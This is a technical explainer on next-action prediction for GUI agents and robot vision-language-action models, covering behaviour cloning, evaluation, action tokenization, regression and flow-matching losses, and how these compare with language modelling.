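# Next-action prediction in multimodal agent models: what it measures and how it differs from language modelling

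## What a next-action predictor does

A next-action predictor is a machine-learning model that receives an instruction and a view of a screen or physical scene, and outputs the next action, such as a click, some typed text or a short movement of a robot arm. A phone, computer or robot carries out the action, the view changes, and the model predicts again. Developers use these models to operate apps and websites on a person's behalf and to control robots. Most of the models learn, at least at first, from recordings of people doing the same kind of task, and researchers often grade them by how closely their predictions match what the person in a recording did.

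### Setting an alarm on a phone

A GUI agent is a model that operates a graphical user interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. To train and test such agents, Li, Bishop and colleagues gathered 15,283 recordings of people using 833 Android apps (*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, 2024). One example task is "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am".

At each step, the agent's input consists of an instruction, an observation and a history. The instruction stays the same throughout. The observation is what the model receives at that moment, usually a screenshot. The history is a record of the steps so far, often just a list of past actions. For example, the prompt in *Video2GUI* (2026), a project on pretraining GUI agents, contains the screenshot, the goal, the previous actions, a list of permitted actions and a request for the next action in JSON, a plain-text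 data format. The model outputs a single action, which changes the environment. In Li and colleagues' format, a tap looks like `{"action_type":"click","x":540,"y":1980}`, where `x` and `y` give a position on the screen.

A run of the alarm task might go like this (the screens are illustrative):

| Observation | History | Predicted action | New observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Empty | Open the Clock app | List of alarms, with a plus button |
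| List of alarms | Opened Clock | Click the plus button | Clock face for choosing the hour |
| Clock face | Two earlier actions | Click the 6 | Time reads 6:00 AM |
| Time reads 6:00 AM | Three earlier actions | Click OK | New alarm, with a row of day buttons |
| Row of day buttons | Four earlier actions | Click the S for Saturday | Alarm reads "Sat, 6:00 AM" |
| Finished alarm | Five earlier actions | Terminate, "successful" | None; the run ends |

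Position matters in the fifth step because the row holds two buttons marked S, and the click has to land on the right one. Researchers use the term "grounding" for locating the thing an instruction refers to, on the screen or in a physical scene. The last step is an artificial "terminate" action. People who record a task just stop when they have finished, so Li and colleagues added this action to the end of every recording to give the model an example of stopping.

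Some agents also write a line of reasoning before they act. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025), a paper on checking agents' steps, gives an example in which an agent setting an 11:00 alarm writes that the hour is already set and the minutes come next, then clicks "00". Only the click affects the phone. In another of the paper's examples, the agent reasons correctly about the Wi-Fi switch but clicks the Bluetooth switch.

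### Putting a ball in a basket

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the source of the robot example, Cowling (2026) tested four kinds of model on a low-cost tabletop arm. The scene contains a green ball, two red balls and a basket. The instruction begins "Pick up the green ball and place it in the basket", then rules out the red balls.

The observation here is two camera images, one from a fixed camera facing the workspace and one from a camera on the gripper, plus six numbers giving the current positions of the five arm joints and the gripper. The action is six target positions for the same joints and gripper. The robot grasps the ball when these targets bring the gripper around the ball and close it, and the output contains no separate command such as "grasp".

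Because each action covers so little movement, the models predict many at once, in a group called an action chunk. Two of Cowling's four models, SmolVLA and π0.5, predict chunks of 50 actions, and the arm executes all 50 before the model predicts again. At 30 actions a second, the frame rate of the recordings, a 50-action chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds.

Suppose the arm starts at rest. The first chunk, which contains 300 numbers, swings it towards the green ball. The camera images and joint readings have now changed, and the ball is large in the gripper's view. The model uses this new observation to predict a chunk that lowers the gripper and closes it. Later chunks lift the ball, carry it and release it. The input includes no list of past actions, so the model has to infer how far the task has progressed from the images and the arm's pose. Cowling counts a success only if the ball is in the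 basket within 30 seconds.

### Policies, trajectories and success

In both examples the model serves as a policy, that is, a model used to choose actions from an instruction, the current observation and sometimes the history. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, write it as a probability:

$$\pi(a_t \mid \ell, h_t, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $o_t$ the current observation, and $h_t$ the history, which in their notation includes every earlier observation and action. The expression is the probability that the policy gives to an action in that situation. For the list of alarms, a policy might give 0.85 to tapping the plus button, 0.10 to scrolling down the list, and the remainder to other actions. The system can then take the most probable action or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The same idea applies to the ball task,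 except that the expression omits the history and the action is a whole chunk.

The observation usually captures only part of the state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. On a computer, the state would include every running process, while a screenshot shows only the app in front. This is one reason for keeping a history. A list with a 6:00 alarm looks the same whether the agent created the alarm a moment ago or the user created it last month.

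A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from the start of an attempt to its end. When the policy chooses the actions, the attempt is called a rollout. Task success is a property of the whole rollout. Yang and colleagues score a rollout 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The task success rate is the average score over many rollouts.

### From describing images to acting

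Most current policies of this kind begin as vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. These models have learned from huge quantities of web data what alarm clocks, baskets and plus buttons look like and which words go with them, but the text they produce doesn't move anything.

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) closed that gap directly by writing robot recordings as questions and answers. Each question is what action the robot should take to do a given task, and each answer is a string of whole numbers that encodes how to move and turn the robot's hand and how far to open the gripper. They then trained existing vision-language models on these pairs alongside ordinary web data, without adding new parts to the network. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA).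 A VLA is a policy that maps images and an instruction to actions, usually built on a model pretrained on images and text. SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs of a later design, in which a separate network, the action expert, produces the movements. Cowling's other two models, ACT and Diffusion Policy, take no language input, so they are policies but not VLAs.

For a GUI agent the step is shorter, since a click with two coordinates is already text. Designs differ mainly in how they divide the work. Yang and colleagues study "native" agents, in which a single model takes the instruction and the screen and outputs an executable action. In other systems, one model plans the action in words ("click the submit button") and a second component finds the coordinates.

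### What did the demonstrator do next?

The training data consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task that include the observations and usually the actions. Li and colleagues had workers operate a real phone through a web page, which stored a screenshot after every action. Before each action the worker typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". Cowling's operator steered the robot by moving a second, matching arm, and recorded 225 demonstrations of about 17 seconds each.

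Behaviour cloning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Each recording is cut into single steps, and each step pairs the instruction, the history and the observation with the action the person took. Training moves the model's output closer to that action. A companion paper, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), reduces the task to one question, put here in slightly more general terms: given what is visible now, what did the demonstrator do next?

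A next-action predictor predicts the single next step that one person took. The prediction is correct if it matches that step, regardless of whether the task succeeds, such as whether an alarm goes off or a ball lands in a basket. Cowling's operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before starting to move, so the correct prediction for those frames is to hold still.

Some developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions and receives rewards. This stage can still train the model to predict the demonstrated action. In Yang and colleagues' version, the reward for each step depends on whether the model's action matches the demonstrated one, because trying out actions on live websites and phones is expensive.

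### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

Offline evaluation, one of two ways to test a trained policy, scores predicted actions against recorded ones without carrying them out. In the alarm task, suppose the model receives the recorded list of alarms and predicts a click on the Timer tab instead of the plus button. The evaluation counts this as an error but still gives the model the next recorded screen, the clock face, as if it had chosen the plus button. The history also lists the demonstrator's actions rather than the model's, and Li and colleagues point out that those earlier actions most likely succeeded.

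In closed-loop evaluation, which GUI papers call online evaluation, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. The same mistaken click now opens the timer screen, which may not occur in any demonstration of setting an alarm, and the agent has to recover from there or fail. One mistake can lead to others, and offline tests don't measure this effect.

Offline scoring can also be too harsh. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that is asked to set a weekday alarm and first checks whether one already exists. If the demonstrator went straight to the plus button, scrolling down the list to check counts as a wrong prediction. In a closed-loop test, the check adds one step and might prevent a duplicate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that offline evaluation gives no credit for taking another route to the goal or for correcting a mistake.

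Next-action prediction is attractive because measuring it takes little time or labour. Cowling needed 17 days to run and score 1,340 rollouts on the real arm, and someone had to reset the scene by hand each time. Scoring one trained ACT model against demonstrations held out from training took about three minutes.

### A short history

Behaviour cloning is older than any of these models, and the early cases were in driving. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, not by imitating a driver. Two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described training the network to imitate a human driver, with the live camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output. After about five minutes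 of this training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

Pomerleau also noticed that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to produce 14 more views of the van out of position, and worked out the corrective steering for each. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, later trained a much larger network to map pixels from a single front-facing camera to steering commands, again with the human steering angle as the only training signal.

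Researchers were already training robot policies and interface agents on demonstrations before 2023, but three works from that year used a bigger model or broader data. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2, which has up to 55 billion parameters, on demonstrations that 13 robots collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,350 tasks from 137 real websites, and its objective is to predict the next action from the task, the current page and the previous actions. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for phones on a far larger scale, with 715,142 recordings of screenshots and finger gestures.

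*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes a typical GUI agent today as one that receives a screenshot as input, sometimes with a structured description of the interface, reasons about the next step and outputs mouse, keyboard or touch actions. Robot policies such as π0.5 join a pretrained vision-language model to an action expert that outputs chunks of movement.

The training question has changed much less than the models, and researchers still commonly score models by whether their predicted action matches the one recorded from a human. But the person who asked for the alarm wants to wake up at six on Saturday. What does a good score show about a model's ability to complete the task?

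## How actions are encoded and learned

To train a policy by behaviour cloning, developers choose an encoding and a loss. The encoding turns a click or an arm movement into symbols or numbers that a network can output. The loss measures how far that output is from what the demonstrator did, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. These choices mostly affect precision and speed if all the demonstrators did the same thing, but if they did different things, the choice of loss can determine whether the policy works or crashes.

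### A click as a line of text

GUI agents usually write their actions as text. Yang and colleagues allow 13 action types, including Click, Write, Scroll, Wait and Terminate, and put every action into the same JSON fields. In one of their training examples, the user wants the botanical name of the ihi plant and the agent has just opened a plant app called Blossom. The target output, condensed here, contains a reasoning trace and then an action:

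```
Reasoning: Blossom is open on its search page. To look up the ihi
plant, I have to activate the search bar near the centre first.
```

{"action_description": "Tap the plant-name search bar",
 "action_type": "Click",
 "action_target": "Search bar under the page title",
 "value": "None",
 "point_2d": [500, 397]}
```

The phone uses only the type, the value (for example, text to type) and the point to carry out the action. The description goes into the history at the next step. Some of Yang and colleagues' models give the point in pixels and others on a scale from 0 to 1000, depending on the vision-language model each was built on. On the 0–1000 scale, [500, 397] is halfway across the screen and about 40% of the way down, or pixel (540, 953) on this 1080 by 2400 display.

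The model generates this output one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Let $x$ be the instruction, history and screenshot, and $y$ the whole target output, made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The loss is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, x)$$

A target token adds 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Developers train language models with the same loss.

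The training loss sums over the reasoning tokens as well as the action tokens. Most recordings of people contain little or no reasoning, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write it afterwards, using the recorded action as a reference. Their agent therefore learns to reproduce a machine-written rationale followed by a click at the point a person chose. The rationales average 210 tokens per step, which is partly why they train most of their models with extra weight on the action tokens.

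### Cutting a movement into 256 bins

A robot's target joint positions are real numbers, but a model that outputs tokens needs a finite set of symbols for them. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common method, uniform binning. It divides the range that each action dimension covers in the training data into equal bins, usually 256, and replaces each value with its bin number.

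Suppose a joint's range is −1 to 1, divided into 256 equal bins, and the demonstrator moved it to 0.31. Each bin is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. The value is 1.31 above the bottom of the range, which is 167.68 bin widths, so it falls in bin 167, counting from 0. If the policy later outputs 167, the software can convert it to the middle of that bin, 0.3086. The rounding error is 0.0014 here and is at most half a bin, or about 0.004.

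RT-2 represents bin numbers as ordinary text. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, instead represents bins with the least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both train with cross-entropy, the same loss used for text. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct bin.

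This loss ignores how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. Suppose two policies each give the correct bin, 167, a probability of 0.1, but one puts the remaining 0.9 on bin 168 and the other puts it on bin 67. Both have a loss of 2.3. If each outputs its most probable bin, the first misses by less than a hundredth and the second by 0.78, more than a third of the joint's range. A network can still learn that neighbouring bins go together, because similar scenes in the data lead to neighbouring bins, but the loss doesn't enforce this. Similarly, if a GUI agent's target coordinate is 397, the loss treats 398 and 391 alike as a wrong last digit, though any of the three would probably hit the search bar.

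Binning also produces long outputs, because it uses one token for each action dimension at each time step (*TBD-VLA*, 2026). A 50-step chunk for Cowling's arm would take 300 tokens, generated one after another. Pertsch and colleagues designed compressed action tokens to shorten such sequences.

### Predicting the numbers directly

A network can also output the real numbers themselves, which is called regression. ACT, one of the policies that Cowling tested, outputs a whole chunk in a single pass. Its main loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions:

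$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{HD}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\hat a_{h,d} - a_{h,d}\right|$$

$H$ is the number of steps in the chunk, $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\hat a$ is the prediction and $a$ is the demonstration. For ACT on Cowling's arm, $H$ is 100 and $D$ is six, so the model predicts 600 numbers at once. Regression doesn't require rounding, and a small error now adds less to the loss than a large one. Some regression policies square the differences instead, which gives large errors more weight.

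The drawback is that the network outputs only one action per situation, and which one depends on the loss. Squared error is smallest at the mean of the demonstrated actions, and absolute error at their median, which *Physical AI* notes is taken separately for each coordinate. Either result may be an action that no demonstrator took.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands directly in front of a robot. Half the demonstrators passed it on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. An output of 0 drives straight into it. The observation is identical in every recording, so nothing in the input indicates which side a particular demonstrator chose. Three policies would score as follows on these demonstrations:

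| Policy | Hits the obstacle | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | Every time | 1 | 1 |
| Picks −1 or +1 at random | Never | 2 | 1 |
| Always outputs +1 | Never | 2 | 1 |

The output 0 is at distance 1 from every demonstration, so its squared error and absolute error are both 1. A policy that picks a side at random matches the recording half the time and is off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2 and its average absolute error is 1.

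Training on squared error therefore favours the only policy in the table that crashes, and evaluating on squared error ranks that policy first. Absolute error doesn't separate the three policies, since any fixed output from −1 to +1 scores 1. It works better when the split is uneven. If 60% of the demonstrators went right, absolute error favours the median, +1, which is safe, while squared error favours the mean, 0.2, which probably still hits the obstacle.

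Cross-entropy over bins avoids this problem. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the policy gives probability 0.5 to bin 0 and 0.5 to bin 255, and moving any probability to the middle bins raises it. The policy can then sample a bin from this distribution or take the more probable one, and either way it passes the obstacle.

The same problem affects the scoring of real policies. Cowling observes that on a frame where the demonstrator could reasonably have taken either of two actions, a policy that samples one is sometimes marked wrong because the demonstrator took the other.

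Another remedy is to tell the policy which behaviour to produce. In the obstacle example, adding "pass on the left" to the instruction leaves one correct answer, so even squared error works. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *π0.7*, a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, whose training set includes clumsy and failed attempts. They warn that naive training on such data would average different strategies together. So they label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake, and give the model these labels as input. When they run the robot, they request quality 5 and no mistakes.

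### Repairing a corrupted demonstration

Diffusion and flow matching keep real-valued actions but can still represent paths on both sides of the obstacle. During training, developers add random noise to a demonstrated action and train the network to remove it. To generate an action, the network starts from pure noise and refines it in several steps.

In flow matching, as *Physical AI* writes it, the corrupted action is a mixture of the demonstration $A$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

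$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the clean demonstration. (Some papers, such as *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), use the opposite convention.) The network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the mixture moves as $\tau$ increases. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the correct one, $A - \varepsilon$.

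One training step on the obstacle example, where the action is a single number, goes like this:

1. Take a demonstrated action, here +1.
2. Draw some noise, say −0.6, and a value of $\tau$, say 0.5.
3. Mix them: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2.
4. Give the network the mixture 0.2, the value of $\tau$, the camera images and the instruction. The correct velocity is 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6. If the network outputs 1.1, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25.
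5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The network can't reduce this loss to zero, because the same 0.2 could also have come from a demonstrator who went left, with noise of 1.4, and the correct velocity would then be −2.4. Because the loss is a squared error, the best output is again an average, weighted by how probable each combination of action and noise is, which here is 0.36. But this is an average of the velocities for one mixture, and generation goes through several mixtures before it produces an action.

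For this example it is possible to calculate what a perfectly trained network would output for a mixture $z$:

$$v(z,\tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\tau z}{(1-\tau)^2}\right) - z}{1-\tau}$$

To generate an action, the model starts with a random number, say 0.40, and updates it in five steps. Each step adds 0.2 times the velocity to the current value.

| $\tau$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
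|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

While the noise is heavy, the noisy value could have come from either +1 or −1, so it drifts towards the middle. As the noise shrinks, a value slightly to the right of centre becomes much more likely to be a corrupted +1 than a corrupted −1, and the velocity moves it to +1. In the same way, a start at −0.40 ends at −1. Half of all random starts are positive, so half of the generated actions go right, as in the demonstrations.

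A real policy does this to an entire chunk of actions at once. The π0.7 model starts with noise in place of all 50 future actions and removes the noise in five steps. An action expert with 860 million parameters performs these steps, while a backbone with 4 billion parameters processes the images and text. Designs like this can store the backbone's results and rerun only the smaller expert at each step, which keeps generation fast.

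Diffusion Policy works on the same principle, but its network predicts the added noise instead of a velocity. As Cowling points out, the training loss for all these models measures how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration, averaged over every level of corruption, and it can rise during training while the actions improve. It does not measure the error of the final action.

### Why robots predict chunks

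Action chunks also help with the obstacle. A policy that chose a side 30 times a second could keep switching between left and right and end up in the middle. If it generates the whole movement at once, it chooses only once. Pertsch and colleagues give this consistency as one reason for using chunks. Another is that chunks reduce compounding error, in which one mistake leads to others. *Physical AI* adds that chunks make movement smoother and that a large network doesn't have to run at every time step.

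The benefit depends on choosing the actions in a chunk together. Flow matching adjusts them jointly, and a token model generates each one based on the ones before it. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant, predicts all its outputs in a single pass. *Physical AI* notes that when a single pass produces tokens, the model no longer explicitly represents how they depend on one another. In the obstacle example, sampling the tokens independently could combine the start of a left turn with the end of a right turn.

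A policy that executes a long chunk is slow to react. If someone moves the ball while the arm is moving, the policy can't respond until its next prediction. Many systems therefore execute only the beginning of each chunk and then predict again. This is called receding-horizon control, and *NF-VLA* (2026) attributes it to Diffusion Policy among others. Ai and colleagues execute 15 or 25 of the 50 steps in each π0.7 chunk, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on most of their robots. Cowling's ACT executes all 100 steps of each chunk, which takes about 3.3 seconds at 30 steps a second.

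Predicting each chunk of actions takes time, and a robot that stopped to wait for the next one would move in jerks. During training, Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds at 50 steps a second, so that the model learns to produce chunks that join smoothly onto a movement already under way.

Chunk length also affects what the policy has to predict. Cowling's operator typically paused for 84 steps before moving. In a recording with that pause, a 50-step chunk starting at the first frame contains no movement, while a 100-step chunk includes the start of the reach. GUI agents usually predict one action at a time, since a single click can replace everything on the screen.

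### Predicting the next observation as well

None of these losses refers to what an action does. A policy could match every recorded click and carry no information about the screen that follows. Several models from 2025 and 2026 therefore have an additional training target: what the cameras or the screen will show next. Researchers call many of them world action models. *Physical AI* writes one version as a joint probability, here in slightly simplified form,

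$$p(A, O^{+} \mid h, \ell)$$

where $A$ is the action chunk, $O^{+}$ the future observations, $h$ the history up to and including the present, and $\ell$ the instruction. The extra target needs no additional labelling, because a recording already contains the observations that came next. Video with no record of the actions can train this part of the model too.

There are several ways to build such a model. *RepWAM* (2026) uses one flow-matching objective to train on images and actions together. Instead of generating images, the robot model in *Z-sight* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts how its own vision encoder, the part that turns camera images into numbers, would represent the scene later in the chunk. Both the prediction and the actions start as noise, and the model denoises them together, so the partly denoised prediction can influence the actions.

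Ye and colleagues tested the model on six tasks with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It succeeded in 44 of 60 attempts, compared with 32 for the next best system, Fast-WAM, and 16 for π0.5. The policies trained only on actions often stalled after completing the first stage of a task. But these systems also differ in architecture and pretraining, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the future target.

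Fast-WAM complicates the comparison because it learns from future video in training but doesn't generate it when the robot acts. It still beat the action-only policies on the real robot, which would suggest that much of the benefit of future video comes during training. In simulation, however, Fast-WAM succeeded in 66.0% of attempts, behind GR00T N1.7, an action-only model from NVIDIA, at 72.3%, and Z-sight at 81.9%.

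*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to phones. An existing GUI agent proposes several candidate actions, and a second model scores them. The second model is trained with cross-entropy to pick the recorded action. It also has to predict the next screenshot's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the screenshot, from the same internal representation it uses to score actions.

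Yu and colleagues found that models which generate the full next screen often return something close to the current one, even when the real screen changes a lot. To counter this "identity shortcut", their loss rewards predictions that are close to the next screen's embedding and penalises those close to the current screen's. After training, they discard the predictor and keep only the scorer.

Their method raised success rates by up to 11.6% in offline tests and up to 47.0% in online ones, compared with the same agents working alone. Some of the gain may come from having a second model check the agent's choices. The method also beat approaches that score candidates by generating the next screen, by up to 40.6% online, and cut scoring time by up to 98.9%.

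Ai and colleagues instead give their policy, π0.7, an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, generated by a separate model. The policy then mostly has to infer which movement leads from the present image to the future one. Training went so much faster with these images that the team included them in only a quarter of the examples. *Physical AI* cautions, however, that a generated image in which the task looks finished doesn't show that the robot can reach that state.

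### What developers use in late 2026

Open GUI agents still mostly write their actions as text. Yang and colleagues' agents do so, as do those in *Video2GUI*.

Robot models have moved away from tokens as the final output. According to *Physical AI*, most current general-purpose VLAs add a smaller action expert trained with flow matching or diffusion. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes the same shift. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists π0.5, SmolVLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 among the flow-matching models. World action models are also spreading beyond research prototypes. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that NVIDIA introduced some at a robotics conference in November, where it also presented GR00T 2.

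The older encodings are still used. *TBD-VLA* uses bins, and *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) uses compressed tokens and direct regression alongside two forms of flow matching. Tokens are also useful during training. A new action expert starts with random weights, and *Physical AI* explains that the corrections it sends back can damage what the backbone learned from web data. Training on tokens preserves more of that knowledge, according to work cited in *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026).

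Ai and colleagues combine the two methods in π0.7. The backbone learns to predict compressed action tokens with cross-entropy, while the action expert learns by flow matching, and its gradients are blocked from reaching the backbone. The model thus learns to predict the same demonstrated movements in two encodings, but only the action expert's output moves the robot.

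## How predicting actions differs from predicting text

Once developers write clicks and arm movements as tokens, a policy looks like a language model with extra words in its vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 on this idea, and *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) notes that the usual way of fine-tuning language-model agents treats their behaviour as ordinary text. If next-action prediction is language modelling with another vocabulary, much of what researchers know about language models should carry over, including the value of a low loss. The comparison assumes that the training objective is the same, that tokens carry comparable amounts of information, that a loss means the same thing from one model to the next, and that a model can treat its own outputs as more data.

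### The same objective, spent mostly on prose

GUI agents that write their actions as text and robot policies that output tokens have the same training objective as language models. The objective differs for policies that learn by regression or flow matching, which now include most robot VLAs.

Although action prediction and language modelling can share a loss, what training improves also depends on which tokens make up the output. Standard fine-tuning weights every token equally, including the roughly 210 tokens of reasoning per step in Yang and colleagues' data. Suppose the action takes another 60 tokens, ten of them for the coordinates. The coordinates then make up less than 4% of the output, and the model can lower its loss much more by matching GPT-4.1's phrasing than by predicting the search bar's coordinates correctly.

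Yang and colleagues measured how this affects grounding. They fine-tuned two open vision-language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark for locating interface elements. Accuracy fell as the outputs got longer and was especially poor beyond 250 tokens. That could partly be because harder screens lead to longer reasoning. To address this, they ran a second experiment that varied the smaller model's training data. Training on reasoning and actions together reduced grounding accuracy substantially, while training on the same actions without the reasoning reduced it only slightly.

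Their remedy has two parts. Each step appears in the training data twice, once with its reasoning and once without. The loss also counts action tokens twice and coordinate tokens four times:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\log \pi(c \mid x) + 2\log \pi(a \mid x, c) + 4\log \pi(g \mid x, c, a)}{|c| + 2|a| + 4|g|}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ the reasoning, $g$ the coordinates and $a$ the rest of the action, and bars denote the number of tokens. In the example above, the coordinates' share of the weight rises from 4% to 11%. In the copy without reasoning, their share is 29%.

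Yang and colleagues report these grounding accuracies, in per cent. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Training | 3B, reasoning first | 3B, action only | 7B, reasoning first | 7B, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 73.4 | – | 79.0 | – |
| Examples without reasoning | 73.8 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| Token weights | 76.2 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |

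The weights help, but models that reason first still do worse until the reinforcement-learning stage. The wording of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward in that stage.

Removing the reasoning makes the agents worse at finishing tasks. On AndroidWorld, a closed-loop benchmark of phone tasks, the 3B agent succeeded 25.2% of the time with reasoning and 12.2% when Yang and colleagues removed it from both training and use. The reasoning text is therefore useful, but the loss doesn't weight it by how useful it is.

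Chen and Yuille also object that the shared objective trains the model to imitate the expert's action at each step without contrasting it with a plausible mistake. They therefore sample an action from the model at each recorded step, use the plausible wrong ones as negative examples, and train the model to prefer the expert's action. This improved agents on three benchmarks, including Mind2Web.

Text prediction can have the same imbalance. A language model solving a maths problem may write hundreds of tokens of working before a final answer of two or three. The imbalance is more extreme in GUI agents.

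### When the next token is nearly the last one

Text tokens don't all carry the same amount of information either. After "in spite", "of" is almost certain. But language-model developers reduce this redundancy before training, commonly with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring symbols into new tokens. Frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several.

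Binning does nothing similar for movement. Suppose a joint moves steadily through half its range, or 128 of 256 bins, in one second. At 5 actions a second, each token is about 26 bins from the last. At 50 actions a second, the difference is 2 or 3 bins. At 500, about three in four tokens repeat the previous one, so each token gives the model almost no new information, even though the movement is the same.

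Pertsch and colleagues argue that the similarity between consecutive actions undermines next-token training, because the learning signal from a token is proportional to the information it adds to the tokens before it. A model can get a low loss by copying the most recent action, which during training comes from the demonstration and is nearly the right answer. When the model generates a movement, the most recent action is the model's own output, and copying it keeps the robot still.

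Researchers tested the effect of sampling rate with an artificial task. A small transformer received four random points and had to output a smooth curve through them (a cubic spline) as a sequence of binned values. The researchers varied only how finely they sampled the curve, from 25 to 800 time steps. The predictions were good at low sampling rates, but the error climbed steeply as the rate rose, until the model just repeated the first value. The curves were equally complex at every rate, so the encoding must have caused the failure.

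Their remedy, FAST, compresses each chunk of actions before the model sees it:

1. **Normalise.** For each action dimension, rescale the values so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1. Using percentiles limits the effect of outliers.
2. **Transform.** Apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses for images. It rewrites a sequence as a sum of cosine waves. The slow waves give the overall shape of the movement and the fast ones give abrupt changes.
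3. **Round.** Multiply the coefficients by 10 and round them to whole numbers. Most become zero.
4. **Merge.** List the coefficients with the slowest waves of every dimension first, then use BPE to merge common combinations, including runs of zeros, into single tokens.

For a joint that moves steadily from 0 to 0.7 in eight time steps, the first three stages and their reversal look like this (with the usual orthonormal form of the transform):

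| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Normalised positions | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Cosine coefficients | 0.99, −0.64, 0, −0.07, 0, −0.02, 0, −0.01 |
| Multiplied by 10 and rounded | 10, −6, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Decoded positions | 0.02, 0.11, 0.24, 0.32, 0.38, 0.47, 0.59, 0.69 |

Three numbers now describe the movement to within 0.04. Sampling it at 16 steps instead of eight would still leave only three non-zero coefficients.

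With these tokens, the error in the spline task stayed low at every sampling rate. On real data, one second of two-armed shirt folding at 50 actions a second takes 700 binned tokens but 53 FAST tokens. At 5 actions a second with one arm, the count falls only from 35 to 20. Policies trained on binned tokens made no progress at folding shirts or clearing a table, while those trained on FAST tokens learned both tasks.

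The choice of vocabulary can therefore greatly affect how well a policy works. In *ActionCodec*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same vision-language model with several tokenizers and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Average success was 53.4% with bins, 90.6% with FAST and 95.5% with their own learned tokenizer. Bins can still work well, since VLA-0, the model their binning scheme came from, reached 94.7% with its own training recipe.

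One problem with FAST is that the number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) also describes a trade-off between compression, ease of prediction and a guarantee that any predicted sequence will decode into a movement. *FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that FAST needed 150 to 200 tokens for two seconds of whole-body motion, which took the model about three seconds to generate. The FASTer tokenizer learns a codebook of movement patterns and always uses the same number of tokens, with coarse patterns first and corrections after. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several other learned tokenizers, which differ in how they order tokens and relate them to images and language.

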